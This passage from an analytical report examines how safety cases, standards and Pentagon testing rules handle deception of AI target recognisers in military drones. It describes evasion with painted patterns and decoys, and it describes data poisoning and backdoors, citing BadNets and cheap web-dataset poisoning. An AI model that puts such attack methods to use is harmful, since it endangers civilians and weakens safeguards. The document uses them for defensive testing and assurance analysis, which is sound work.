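A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, name military systems, offshore oil, railways and nuclear power among the fields that require one. They break a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. Their slogan is "if it's not secure, it's not safe", and they argue that a safety case that ignores attackers rests on an unsupported assumption.

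To show the effect, they outlined a case for a device such as a medical infusion pump. The main claim was that the device would work properly in use. Supporting claims covered the present and the future, the user's training, the settings, the supply chain and the example that evaluators had tested. They then asked of each claim what an attacker would change. Much of the case needed new or wider claims, although the hazards had stayed the same.

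The same exercise works on the drone. Suppose its safety case includes the claim that the recogniser stays within the limit of one false alarm per 1,000 buses, and supports it with the earlier test on 10,000 images of ordinary buses. Bloomfield and colleagues would want the case to describe the assumed attackers and their resources. Once the case accounts for someone who may be painting buses, the test no longer supports the claim for all the buses the drone will meet.

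Attackers also learn, so a claim that was true in March may be false by September even if nobody has changed the weapon. The supply chain needs closer attention, because the neural network installed on the drone must be the one the evaluators tested. The evidence is also open to doubt, since a compromised testing tool could hide its own findings. Where an assurance case relies on two safeguards failing independently, an attacker may be able to defeat both at once.

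A security-informed case should also examine the attackers' claims. In 2013 Hugo Teso, a security researcher, used a flight simulator to argue that he could hijack an airliner with an Android phone. Netkachova and Bloomfield argue that a proper case would have shown that the simulation was unrealistic and helped to rebut the claim for certified aircraft. The attacks on radar image files should be examined in the same way.

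The British government has taken up the argument. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* (January 2023), a guidance page from its National Protective Security Authority, repeats the slogan and calls a safety case without security "incomplete and unconvincing". SCSC's *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from a British club for safety engineers, still finds little guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security argument, and offers a framework for one.

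### Why an attack rate is not a failure rate

The main objection is that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack as engineers estimate the failure rate of a bearing. The expected number of wrongful strikes is

number of attempts × chance that an attempt works.

The expected number of bearing failures is the hours in use multiplied by the failures per hour, and records can supply both figures. For the drone, a red team can measure how often an enemy's attempt works but not how many attempts the enemy will make. If 2 per cent of attempts work, the expected number of strikes is 0.1 for five attempts and 10 for 500. Testing the weapon cannot show which estimate is closer, because the number of attempts depends on the enemy's decisions.

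Bloomfield and colleagues concede much of this. They expect that showing security risks are as low as reasonably practicable "will be problematical". British safety law often requires this standard, which means reducing risks until further effort would be out of proportion to the benefit. If a better recogniser might prevent a tenth of a strike or ten strikes, comparing its benefit with its cost does little to show whether the effort is proportionate.

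Leveson and Thomas go further and doubt the probabilities used in ordinary safety work. They argue that probabilities can be calculated only for random events, and that failures of software and people are not random. They cite an aircraft battery whose maker expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Their argument goes too far for a recogniser handling ordinary traffic, because testers can estimate its error rate from a suitable sample. It is much stronger when an enemy chooses the inputs.

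A safety case can include attackers despite this objection, by making a conditional claim. For example, the claim might be that if an enemy has a captured drone, a week to experiment and ordinary paint, no more than 1 per cent of attempts will cause a weapon release. A red team can test this claim, and the result also helps to compare designs, since halving the success rate halves the expected number of strikes for any fixed number of attempts.

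Bloomfield and colleagues use a similar idea from engineering, the design-basis threat, which is the attack a system must be able to withstand, but somebody still has to choose that attack. Netkachova and Bloomfield would define attacks by capability and frequency, and require a justification that the defined attacks adequately represent the possible ones. Capability is easier to specify for a weapon, because captured equipment and intelligence reports show something of what an enemy can do. Frequency remains a matter of judgement, but a conditional claim at least shows that judgement to the official who accepts the risk.

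### What civil standards ask for

Carmakers face a related problem, since a car that misreads the road can kill someone even if no part breaks. They have several standards, but these cover accidents and attacks separately, much as the military documents do.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation. Under Clause 7, developers look for weaknesses in the function and for triggering conditions, such as glare or snow, that could turn a weakness into a hazard. Clauses 10 and 11 cover evaluating known and unknown scenarios. The scope excludes cybersecurity threats, and developers can meet the standard without evidence on deliberate deception. The standard might therefore make no one responsible for a pattern painted to confuse the recogniser, even though the same pattern would be a triggering condition if it appeared by chance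 in an advertisement.

Clause 15 of ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard on cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, sets out a threat analysis in which engineers identify assets, work out how an attacker could compromise them and rate the harm, including harm to safety. One permitted method rates an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment it needs. This is a practical answer to the objection about likelihood, because engineers can estimate effort without predicting how often anyone will try.

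A painted pattern would probably rate as quite feasible if the attacker could practise on a public detector. However, the analysis covers threats to an asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and paint on a roof does not alter the car's data or electronics. A team could interpret integrity broadly enough to include the camera's reading of the scene, and clause 15 would then work as well for paint as for malware. The standard does not specifically require evidence about physical deception of perception, so another team could omit that evidence.

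ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles. Its scope clause covers unsafe behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements. A bus labelled "tank" would count as an insufficient output whatever the cause, so a developer could include painted buses in the safety argument. But the clause describes only what goes wrong inside the AI and does not mention an attacker, so it does not separately require evidence about deliberate deception.

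The University of York's AMLAS method, published in 2021, is guidance for building the machine-learning part of a safety case. It has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training, verifying and deploying. Developers must produce evidence and an argument at each stage, and the requirements must cover performance and robustness, which could include robustness against an attacker. But the method starts from the wider system's safety requirements. If none of those covers an attack such as a painted bus, a developer can complete all six stages using only images of snow, blur and poor light to show robustness.

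Separate guidance from the University of York does discuss attacks. In its example, false data sent to a vehicle's planning software makes the vehicle hit obstacles its laser scanner had detected, or brake suddenly in the middle of a junction. The false data enters after the sensing stage, so this is closer to hacking than to deceiving a sensor with paint or plywood.

None of the four documents explicitly requires tests against a deceptive object, although each has a place where a careful team could include them. Civil practice is still ahead on recognition failures that no enemy causes, because ISO 21448 makes searching for them a separate task.

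### The Army's use of STPA

The clearest public account of American military use of STPA is a 2024 briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, which certifies equipment as safe before soldiers receive it. In the briefing, *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel warns that current safety requirements probably do not suit AI. Mutuel presents STPA as a supplement to the eight-step process that MIL-STD-882E also uses, so a programme can adopt STPA without waiting for a new standard.

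Mutuel's main reason for using STPA is organisational. Traditionally, software safety, cybersecurity, human factors and survivability against enemy threats are separate lines of work, and a problem such as a painted bus could be outside the scope of them all. With STPA, the specialists examine one diagram together, and the analysis can include weaknesses in training and doctrine as well as in the equipment.

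The worked example is a planned Army scout helicopter, which the Army cancelled in February 2024, and the drones it would have launched. The stakeholders listed include commanders, aircrew, special forces and noncombatants. Enemies are deliberately left out because the list is meant to establish what needs protecting, but a separate diagram of the system's surroundings includes threats. According to Mutuel, applying the structure to the Army's future aircraft revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that drew on several disciplines.

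This is documented use on a military system, but the evidence is thin. The briefing does not describe the test cases, so it is unclear whether they included a deceived recogniser. Mutuel also stresses that success depends on the choice of team, and concludes that such analyses are "not a complete solution".

### From a named scenario to a measured rate

Two drones with the same sensors, safeguards and commands but different recognisers would have identical control diagrams, and an STPA team would write "painted roof causes release" for both. If a red team then painted the roofs of 20 buses for each drone, the first might fire at none and the second at 12. The analysis would have led the testers to the right experiment, but they could find the difference between the drones only by running it. Even for the first drone, no releases in 20 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up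 to about 14 per cent.

The National Academies connect work on accidents with work on attacks. They recommend that developers divide a system's conditions of use into a catalogue of scenarios, including any adversarial attacks the system must withstand, and measure performance in each. Every machine-learning component needs testing for robustness to attack. A separate verification team should design the test data, and it can use optimisation software to search for attacks that no person would think of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) could add many scenarios to this catalogue, including decoys, which a team looking only for small changes to images might miss.

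Naming a scenario does not make it easy to fix. The National Academies note that robust accuracy on RobustBench, an established public benchmark, has not risen much above 70 per cent. The benchmark uses ordinary pictures, so the figure does not transfer to weapons, but it shows limited progress on a problem that researchers had clearly identified about a decade ago.

Neither the analysis nor the tests can guarantee that the catalogue is complete. An entry such as "the enemy paints a pattern" covers more patterns than anyone could test, and the red team may not have found the worst one. Detectors for unfamiliar objects have a similar limit. Their measured error rates apply in the field only if the unfamiliar objects in the test resemble those encountered there, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check this before deployment.

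## Pentagon testing rules for AI-enabled weapons

One of the Pentagon's testing rules requires trials against deliberate attempts to fool an AI system. A test official could therefore fairly object that MIL-STD-882E and Directive 3000.09 are the wrong places to look for evidence about deception. The hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E identifies what might go wrong, and the senior review under Directive 3000.09 determines whether to go ahead, but tests supply the data.

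### A manual that binds and a guidebook that advises

Weapons go through two broad kinds of test. In developmental testing, the programme office and its contractor check whether a design works while they can still change it. In operational testing, an agency independent of the programme has ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic conditions.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It applies to programmes on any acquisition route, including secret ones. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as most target recognisers do. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) until test methods for them mature. If a drone learned to recognise tanks from labelled images but learned to fly by trial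 and reward, the manual would cover only part of its software. In March 2026, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a web page of the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), still listed a manual on AI-enabled autonomous systems among those that accompany the office's general testing instruction.

Developmental testing has a guidebook instead, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025). The *DT&E of Software Guidebook* from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering still listed it a year later. In September 2025 the Department of Defense (2025) completed a companion guidebook on autonomous systems, which has a section on Directive 3000.09.

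Pentagon instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides from a webinar on the AI guidebook hosted by the Pentagon information centre CSIAC (2025). A programme can therefore depart from a guidebook without breaking a rule, unless its contract or test plan makes the advice binding.

The manual also contains both duties and options, sometimes on the same subject.

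| Subject | What the manual requires | What it leaves optional or open |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception | Live-fire testing must include evasion and other techniques against AI | Tests of the model itself "may" cover its performance under adversarial attack |
| Changed conditions | Testers keep a separate dataset from the developers, with new kinds of example in it | How many new examples, and how different they are |
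| Model updates | The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests | The criteria |
| Use in the field | Testers must enable "timely detection of data drift" | How soon is timely, and who must act |

### Evasion as a live-fire test

Live-fire testing assesses survivability (whether a system can withstand enemy action) and lethality (whether it destroys what it attacks). For AI systems, the manual adds four kinds of attack: data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), interrogation (querying the system for information), extraction and evasion. Testers must also consider that an enemy could attack the sensors, the data or the model.

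The manual's glossary defines evasion as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system so that it fails in its purpose or gives inaccurate results, and lists fooling an automated detector as an example. A pattern on a bus's roof clearly fits the definition, and a plywood tank probably does too. At least one Pentagon rule therefore requires tests against attempts to deceive recognisers. The hazard standard contains nothing as direct, and the directive's testing clause refers only to countermeasures in general.

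The rule does not specify how hard the testers have to try. Suppose one team downloads a pattern that fools a public detector, paints it on a bus and flies the drone past 20 times. A second team spends a month with the drone's own model and designs a pattern for it. If the first pattern works on 5 per cent of passes, the chance that the first team sees no failure at all is

0.95²⁰,

or about 36 per cent. If the second team's pattern works on 60 per cent of passes, that team is almost certain to see failures. Both teams could report that their tests included evasion.

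The manual makes the second team's work possible. Programme managers must give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, and make the trained model available to the team that plans the tests. With the trained weights, testers can design an adaptive attack, much as DARPA's red team is meant to do when it receives inside information. Outside researchers lack this advantage and usually have to work with a substitute model. But no clause requires the testers to use the weights this way.

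Each test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the programme will derive others to suit its mission. Precision is the share of detections that are real, so it depends on what the testers put in the scene. In the earlier example of 10 launchers and 40 decoys, the camera's precision was 28 per cent, but it would have been 100 per cent without the decoys. Robust accuracy is not among the required measures, although a programme could add it.

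Live-fire testing assesses survivability and lethality, which could lead testers to focus on missed targets rather than false ones. If a drone overlooks a painted tank, the tank survives and can shoot back. A painted bus that the drone mistakes for a target does not threaten the drone or its mission in the same way. A team short of time might reasonably spend all its evasion trials on hidden tanks, which would satisfy the manual without testing whether the drone misidentifies buses.

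Operational testing has a safety clause that might fill this gap, but the clause's example leaves out civilians, such as the passengers of a bus. Testers must evaluate system safety, which the manual illustrates as minimising accidents, mistakes or misuse that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems". Because this is only an example, it does not forbid testers to consider civilians, and Directive 3000.09, which test plans must satisfy where it applies, covers harm to them. Still, a tester who worked only from this clause would be thinking about the drone's crew and hardware.

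### Data the developer has never seen

The manual deals with changed conditions considerably better than either regime. It separates data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first and tune it on the second. Developers and testers share the third, which is for measuring the finished model. Only the testers hold the fourth, the independent test set. It must represent real operations and share no images with the other three sets. It must also include examples unlike the training data, so that testers can see whether the model copes with changing conditions.

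An independent set of this kind would probably have exposed the Air Force program's failure on a new sensor and angle. It would also help avoid the near-duplicate images that may have inflated the networks' scores in the MSTAR experiments.

Choosing which unfamiliar conditions to include is difficult. To judge whether a test is adequate, the manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and checking whether combinations of features found in the field also appear in the dataset. Four conditions with three settings each, such as weather, viewing angle, terrain and type of disguise, produce 81 combinations. With combinatorial testing, one of the methods the manual names, nine well-chosen flights can cover every pair of settings at least once.

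Nine flights can reveal a failure caused by snow and a steep viewing angle together. They are less likely to find one that needs three particular settings at once, such as snow, a steep angle and a heated decoy, because they cover only nine of the 27 combinations of settings for any three conditions. Simulation can cover many of the others, and the manual expects programmes to use it for rare and dangerous situations, but a simulated decoy can be only as accurate as its modellers' knowledge of the real one.

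The manual also has testers build the independent set from existing scenarios, such as those the department uses for defence planning. Planning scenarios are a sensible source for terrain and weather, which change slowly. But they describe wars that officials have already imagined, so they are a poor source for decoys if the enemy changes its tactics every week. The manual partly allows for this by suggesting that the set should grow over time.

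### When a new model needs a new test

A programme manager must plan for the weapon's life after fielding, including the criteria that will trigger new operational and live-fire tests. The test strategy must list the measures testers must recheck as sensors, data or threats change. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain the models, and what testing follows. These requirements are far more specific than the directive's call for "appropriate" tests after a change.

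Each programme sets its own criteria, and criteria that seem careful can miss deception. Suppose retraining cuts the recogniser's mistakes on ordinary buses from 10 in 1,000 to 5, but raises the share of painted buses it calls tanks from 2 to 10 per cent. If the evasion tests are repeated only when accuracy on ordinary traffic falls, the update looks like an improvement and nobody repeats them. A programme could avoid this by keeping the patterns from earlier attacks and running them against every new version, which software can do overnight. The manual already tells testers to automate regression and security testing as far as possible, so this would be a small addition. Designing new patterns to fool the new version would take longer.

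Testers must also support monitoring of the weapon in use, for example with automatic alerts and a way to restore an earlier version of the model. Drift detection works well for snow, which alters every image a drone takes that day, but badly for a single painted bus among 500 ordinary vehicles, because one image barely changes the averages used to detect drift.

### Who approves the plans and who sees the results

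The manual applies to AI systems generally, but the Pentagon's independent test office does not examine them all. Its director, the director of operational test and evaluation, keeps a list of programmes under oversight. By law the office oversees the department's major acquisition programmes, and the director can add others. Programmes on the list must follow the office's procedures for reviewing and approving test plans, and only the director can grant them exceptions to the manual.

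For programmes off the list, the same manual applies, but the service buying the weapon generally approves its own test plans. A fighter aircraft will be on the list, but a cheap drone with a new recogniser may well not be unless the director adds it, and the Pentagon is trying to move fastest on cheap drones. The manual might not apply at all to commercial drones that a unit bought outside the normal acquisition system, since it covers weapons acquired through that system or a recognised alternative. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024), issued the same day, covers how programmes write their test master plans and strategies.

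Suppose a red team finds that a pattern makes the drone fire at buses. Under the AI manual, testers are to deliver their reports according to the general testing instruction and the software testing manual. The AI manual does not list as recipients the officials who accept risk under MIL-STD-882E or the senior reviewers under Directive 3000.09. Safety information does flow to testers, who must plan how to assess safety in critical AI functions and are to seek contract terms that give them access to the developer's safety documents.

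The test result could still reach both groups. The programme manager takes part in the testing and is responsible for the hazard record, and the operational test office has a seat on the working group that prepares senior reviews. But a semi-autonomous drone needs no senior review. That leaves the programme manager, who would have to pass on news that may delay the programme.

### Fewer people to ask

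The test office lost about half its staff less than six months after the manual took effect. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and end its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

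He had a point, since the services' own agencies run the tests and the cut left in place the people who fly the drones or paint the buses. But it removed people who read the plans and challenge the conclusions. This matters for evasion tests because a weak test and a strong one can look alike on paper, and it takes someone who knows the field to ask what the attackers knew about the model.

The Pentagon's AI office is also short of staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the 14 October 2026 report that is the source of the survey of ten projects, says the office's Responsible AI Division is meant to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division has three posts filled. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, or 126 for each person in the division, though the military services are supposed to do most of the work themselves.

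According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI plan were still unfinished in April 2026. The working council where the services share methods did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said collaboration could have eased problems they had during that time. The department accepted both of the watchdog's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. A representative of the watchdog confirmed to NPR, in a story carried by KJZZ, that the department had done neither by 22 October.

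The survey's findings on the projects themselves were mixed. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that most had taken at least first steps to set up oversight and apply the department's tenets. Six of the ten officials told the auditors that their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is mildly encouraging, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs after deployment. Such monitoring is how most programmes would notice that a fielded model needs a new test.

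The survey concerned the responsible-AI tenets, so none of this measures compliance with the test manual. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, stressed to NPR that the memo behind the tenets is not a department instruction. A project could do poorly against the tenets and still run excellent evasion trials, or the reverse.

Public accounts of particular trials are rare and contain little about deception. In October 2026 ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* described target-recognition software that an Army research centre had tried with an operational unit and adapted in response to the soldiers' comments. The Army trains the software on images from varied environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions, and plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. This training addresses changed conditions and one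 kind of deception, camouflage. The article does not mention trials with decoys or with civilian vehicles disguised as targets. Training a model to detect camouflaged targets might even make it more likely to identify a tank where there is none, and only a test that includes disguised civilian vehicles would show whether it does.

### The price of waiting

Troops go without a weapon while it is being tested. Hegseth made this argument in general terms in a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, saying that for military AI the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The argument is strongest for defences against drones, because drones can kill soldiers while testing continues.

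Suppose a new counter-drone gun would save two lives a month, and a full set of deception tests would delay it by three months, so that six lives would be lost to the delay. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance the gun has a flaw which an enemy would exploit to kill 30 people before anyone corrected it, and that the tests would certainly find the flaw. The tests would save three lives on average, fewer than the six lost to the delay, so the army should field the gun at once. If the same tests took one month, only two lives would be lost to the delay and the tests would be worth doing.

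All these figures are invented, but they show why a test's length matters as much as its quality. The Government Accountability Office reached a similar view in December 2025 after examining weapons testing as a whole. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the office found leading companies bring products to market quickly by testing early and repeatedly, and that Pentagon policies for most large programmes largely fail to reflect this. The department agreed fully with seven of the office's 13 recommendations, partly with five, and rejected one. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposes saving time by adapting test-range safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash with nobody aboard poses a different risk to life. More flights per month would also give testers more chances to try a new decoy.

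Hegseth has gone further for counter-drone weapons, issuing directions in late September 2026 that limited repeated weapons safety reviews and allowed interim approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a version dated 5 November directs officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge. The changes in the corrected copy mostly concern which lawyers handle the legal reviews.

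Repeating a safety review makes little sense when one base wants the same gun that another already uses, but it makes more sense if developers have since retrained the recogniser or the second base is beside an airport. Interim approval can be a good compromise if it has limits, such as requiring an operator to confirm each shot until the deception tests are complete. The rule on recording delays is harder to defend as it stands. An official who refuses a request must explain the refusal immediately, while the harm from approving an easily fooled weapon may not appear for months, and then only in an accident report. The Patriot crews' training in 2003 had a similar imbalance between misses and false alarms.

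A second argument for speed is that field use exposes faults that test ranges miss, such as Patriot's false missile tracks in Kuwait. Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's drive to speed up autonomous warfare, reflects this view and relies on competitions, exercises and combat performance to show which systems work.

Which drone wins a competition depends on the targets the organisers choose. Suppose drone A hits 90 of 100 ordinary targets but only 30 of 100 painted ones, while drone B hits 80 and 70. If a share p of the targets are painted, A hits 90 − 60p per hundred and B hits 80 − 10p, which are equal when p is 0.2. With no painted targets, A wins by 90 to 80, and the Pentagon would buy the worse drone for any war in which the enemy paints more than one target in five. Adding a few dozen painted targets, and some painted buses with a penalty for hitting them, would cost the organisers very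 little.

Combat tests a drone against a real enemy, but the enemy chooses when to use its best tricks. A drone may do well for months against troops who have not yet learned to fool it, and an opponent who has found a pattern that reliably fools it has reason to save that pattern for a major attack. Combat records also miss some failures. Video of a strike on a decoy may show the plywood in the wreckage, but when the drone flies past a painted tank, the software records an empty field. Analysts could catch some of these missed targets by watching a sample of the footage in which the recogniser found nothing, which takes hours of their time but doesn't delay delivery of the weapon.

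## The evidence that neither hazard analysis nor autonomy review requires

A programme office with little time will mostly produce the evidence its rules require. The table below compares ten kinds of evidence about deception and changed conditions with the text of three documents.

"Required" means a clause mandates the item or something very close to it. "Implied" means a broader duty would naturally include the item. "Recommended" means the item is preferred but not mandatory. The marks for MIL-STD-882E are based on Sections 3 and 4 of the Department of Defense's 2012 text, the only sections that bind a contractor when the contract names no extra tasks. The second column covers the Department's 2023 directive. The third covers its manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems and leaves out the guidebooks, which are only advisory.

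| Evidence | MIL-STD-882E | Directive 3000.09 | Testing manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated threat model | Absent | Implied (1.2.a(1)(a), 4.1.d(3)(a)) | Implied (3.4.b) |
| Robust accuracy under adaptive physical attack | Absent | Implied (2.9.b(4)) | Implied (3.1.b(1), 3.4.a) |
| Error rates on decoys and look-alikes | Recommended (4.3.3.b(1)) | Implied (4.1.c(3), glossary entry "failure") | Implied (3.4.a, 4.1.a(5)) |
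| A measured operating envelope | Implied (4.3.2) | Implied (1.2.a(1)(b), 4.1.d(4)) | Required (4.3.b(3)) |
| Calibration | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Absent | Implied (4.1.d(2)) | Implied (4.3.b(5), 4.3.b(6)) |
| Failure shared across a fleet | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Origin of training data | Absent | Implied (1.2.a(2)(c), 1.2.f(3)) | Required (3.2.b(1)(c), 4.1.b(2)) |
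| Operators' ability to notice deception | Absent | Implied (2.9.b(8)) | Implied (3.3.a(3)(f)) |
| Retesting when the enemy adapts | Implied (4.3.8) | Implied (2.9.b(3), 4.1.a) | Required (4.1.a(9), 4.1.a(11)) |

Neither regime explicitly requires any of the ten items of evidence, and the testing manual requires three. Some of the marks are debatable. The safety standard prefers representative data on how often a hazard occurs, but this applies to hazards in general, so decoy error rates could be marked absent on a strict reading. The directive's clause on auditable data sources could be read generously as requiring a record of where training images came from. None of the three documents can reasonably be read as covering calibration or shared failure.

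### Naming the attacker and counting successes

A threat model can fit in a paragraph. For the drone that fires at any vehicle scoring 0.80 or higher for "tank", the threat model might assume that the enemy has one captured drone for a month, cannot read the model's weights, and can spend $500 per vehicle on paint, plywood and heaters. A second version might assume that the enemy has the weights. Without a threat model, a reviewer cannot tell which enemies the test results cover.

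In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, describe how a red team could work from a threat model. The team agrees on the threat models and rules of engagement before it looks for weaknesses. It includes specialists in attacks on machine learning, and its members are independent of the developers so that an unwelcome finding does not damage their careers. The team then measures how each successful attack affects the whole system's task as well as the model.

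To estimate robust accuracy under physical attack, the team would paint its patterns on real vehicles and fly the drone past them. The result is more informative if the team also reports how much work went into the patterns. Suppose the best pattern causes a missile release on 3 of 100 passes after two days' work, 20 after ten days and 22 after thirty. The levelling off suggests, but does not prove, that more work of the same kind would add little. If the thirty-day figure were 55 instead, the team would probably have stopped too early. After only two days, the team would report the same 3 per cent in both cases.

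The team also needs to retest the winning pattern on new passes, because the highest score among many patterns is partly due to luck. If 50 patterns each have a true success rate of 3 per cent and the team flies 20 passes with each, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one pattern succeeds on 15 per cent or more of its passes.

Measuring error rates on decoys and look-alikes requires objects to photograph. If the recogniser rejects all of 60 independently built decoys, its acceptance rate for decoys of that quality is probably below 5 per cent. Someone other than the developer should build the decoys, since a developer will tend to build ones the software can already reject. Look-alikes include fuel lorries, farm machinery and anything else that belongs on the road. Before development, the directive's senior reviewers must verify that a weapon's design and planned use account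 for "risks to non-targets". Error rates by vehicle type would be natural evidence for that check, but the clause does not require them.

### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the drone passes 300 vehicles that it should not attack and never fires. If its true rate of wrong engagements is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If a drone's true rate of wrong engagements is p, the chance that it makes none in 300 trials is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5 per cent when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.0099. A drone with a true rate of 1 per cent would pass the test slightly less than one time in twenty, so if there are no wrong engagements, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. A single wrong engagement would raise that limit to about 1.6 per cent. To restore the 1 per cent limit, the testers would need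 about 470 trials with no more than one wrong engagement.

Thirty passes over each of 10 buses are not 300 independent trials. If the recogniser misidentifies a given bus either on every pass or on none, they amount to 10 trials, and 10 trials without an error rule out only error rates above 26 per cent.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those tested. If 290 of the passes took place in summer and 10 in snow, the snow results alone again exclude only rates above 26 per cent. If no bus had a painted roof, the test sets no limit for buses with one, and the drone might fire at every one of them.

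A measured operating envelope shows such holes because it gives the number of trials and errors for each combination of conditions. Three kinds of weather and four kinds of vehicle give 12 combinations, which would need 3,600 clean passes to reach the 1 per cent limit in every one. With 30 clean passes in each, the total drops to 360 and the limit rises to 9.5 per cent. A programme might reasonably accept the higher limit for some combinations and forbid the weapon's use in others.

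The testing manual comes close to requiring this evidence, since testers must define the "operational space" and explain the system's performance across all of it. But the clause does not mention countermeasures, so a programme could define the space by weather and terrain and omit countermeasures such as paint. Smith and colleagues also propose that assessors compare the training data with samples from the place of use, which can reveal a missing condition before any flight trial.

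Collecting calibration data would take almost no extra effort, because the same trials produce a score for every vehicle and testers only have to keep it. With 100 vehicles that score about 0.84 for "tank", they could measure the true share of tanks to within roughly 7 percentage points. They would need to repeat the check in each part of the envelope, as shown by the Air Force program whose confidence was 90 per cent and accuracy 25 per cent.

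The rules on unfamiliar inputs mostly concern slow drift and barely address a single odd vehicle. SCSC, the British club for safety engineers, sets a more direct objective, that autonomous systems tolerate operational inputs "inconsistent with training inputs". A developer could produce evidence for this by leaving one type of vehicle out of the training data, showing it to the finished recogniser, and counting how often the drone holds its fire. The developer would also need to count how often the drone holds its fire on familiar tanks, because a drone that never fires would get a perfect score on the first count.

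### One flaw in a hundred weapons

Suppose an army sends 100 drones into battle and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a friendly convoy. If these failures are independent, an average of one drone will attack a convoy. The chance that none will is 37 per cent, and the chance that five or more will is about 0.3 per cent.

Now suppose that all 100 drones run the same recogniser, and that there is a 1 per cent chance the enemy has found a pattern that makes it fail. Either every drone fails or none does. The average is still one failure, so a risk assessment that uses only averages will treat the two fleets as equal. A commander could plan around losing a convoy or two to the first fleet, but the second could destroy a brigade's transport in an afternoon.

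Most real fleets fall somewhere between. If n weapons each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two, the variance of the number of failures is

n p (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

For these 100 drones, the standard deviation is about 1 when the correlation ρ is zero and about 10 when ρ is one. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 3.3.

The Department of Defense's safety standard rates the probability of a mishap for a whole fleet as well as for a single item. The fleet ratings describe how often mishaps will occur across the inventory, but they do not distinguish 100 separate mishaps from 100 simultaneous ones. The severity scale does not either, because a single death already puts a mishap in the top category.

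Testers could measure shared failure by showing the same painted and disguised vehicles to several drones and software versions and recording which errors they share. Suppose two recognisers from different companies each fail on 2 per cent of these vehicles. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.04 per cent. If testers find that both fail on 1.5 per cent, three-quarters of each recogniser's failures are shared, and buying from two companies has provided little protection. The failures may overlap because both companies adapted the same public detector.

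Shared software also reduces the number of independent trials. If 100 identical drones each make three passes over one painted bus, the 300 passes test one model on one pattern. They can show whether dust on a lens or a worn gimbal makes a difference, but they show very little about how the model would respond to another pattern.

### Where the training images came from

An enemy with access to the training images can put a weakness into the model instead of searching for one. This is called data poisoning, and its most dangerous form is the backdoor, in which the model learns to associate a particular mark with the wrong answer. For example, the enemy adds images of tanks marked with a yellow square and labels them "truck". The trained model works normally until it is shown a tank with a yellow square, which it classifies as a truck.

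In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a backdoor into a detector for American road signs. The detector handled ordinary signs about as well as one without the backdoor, but it read more than 90 per cent of stop signs with a small sticker as speed limits. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25 per cent on average. That result matters for weapons whose developers retrain a public detector on military images.

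The team controlled the training, which is a lot to assume of an enemy. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined a cheaper attack. Some large public image collections are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and change the pictures. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of a collection of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images. A military programme that collects its own radar images does not face this danger, although its contractors and labellers could still tamper with the images.

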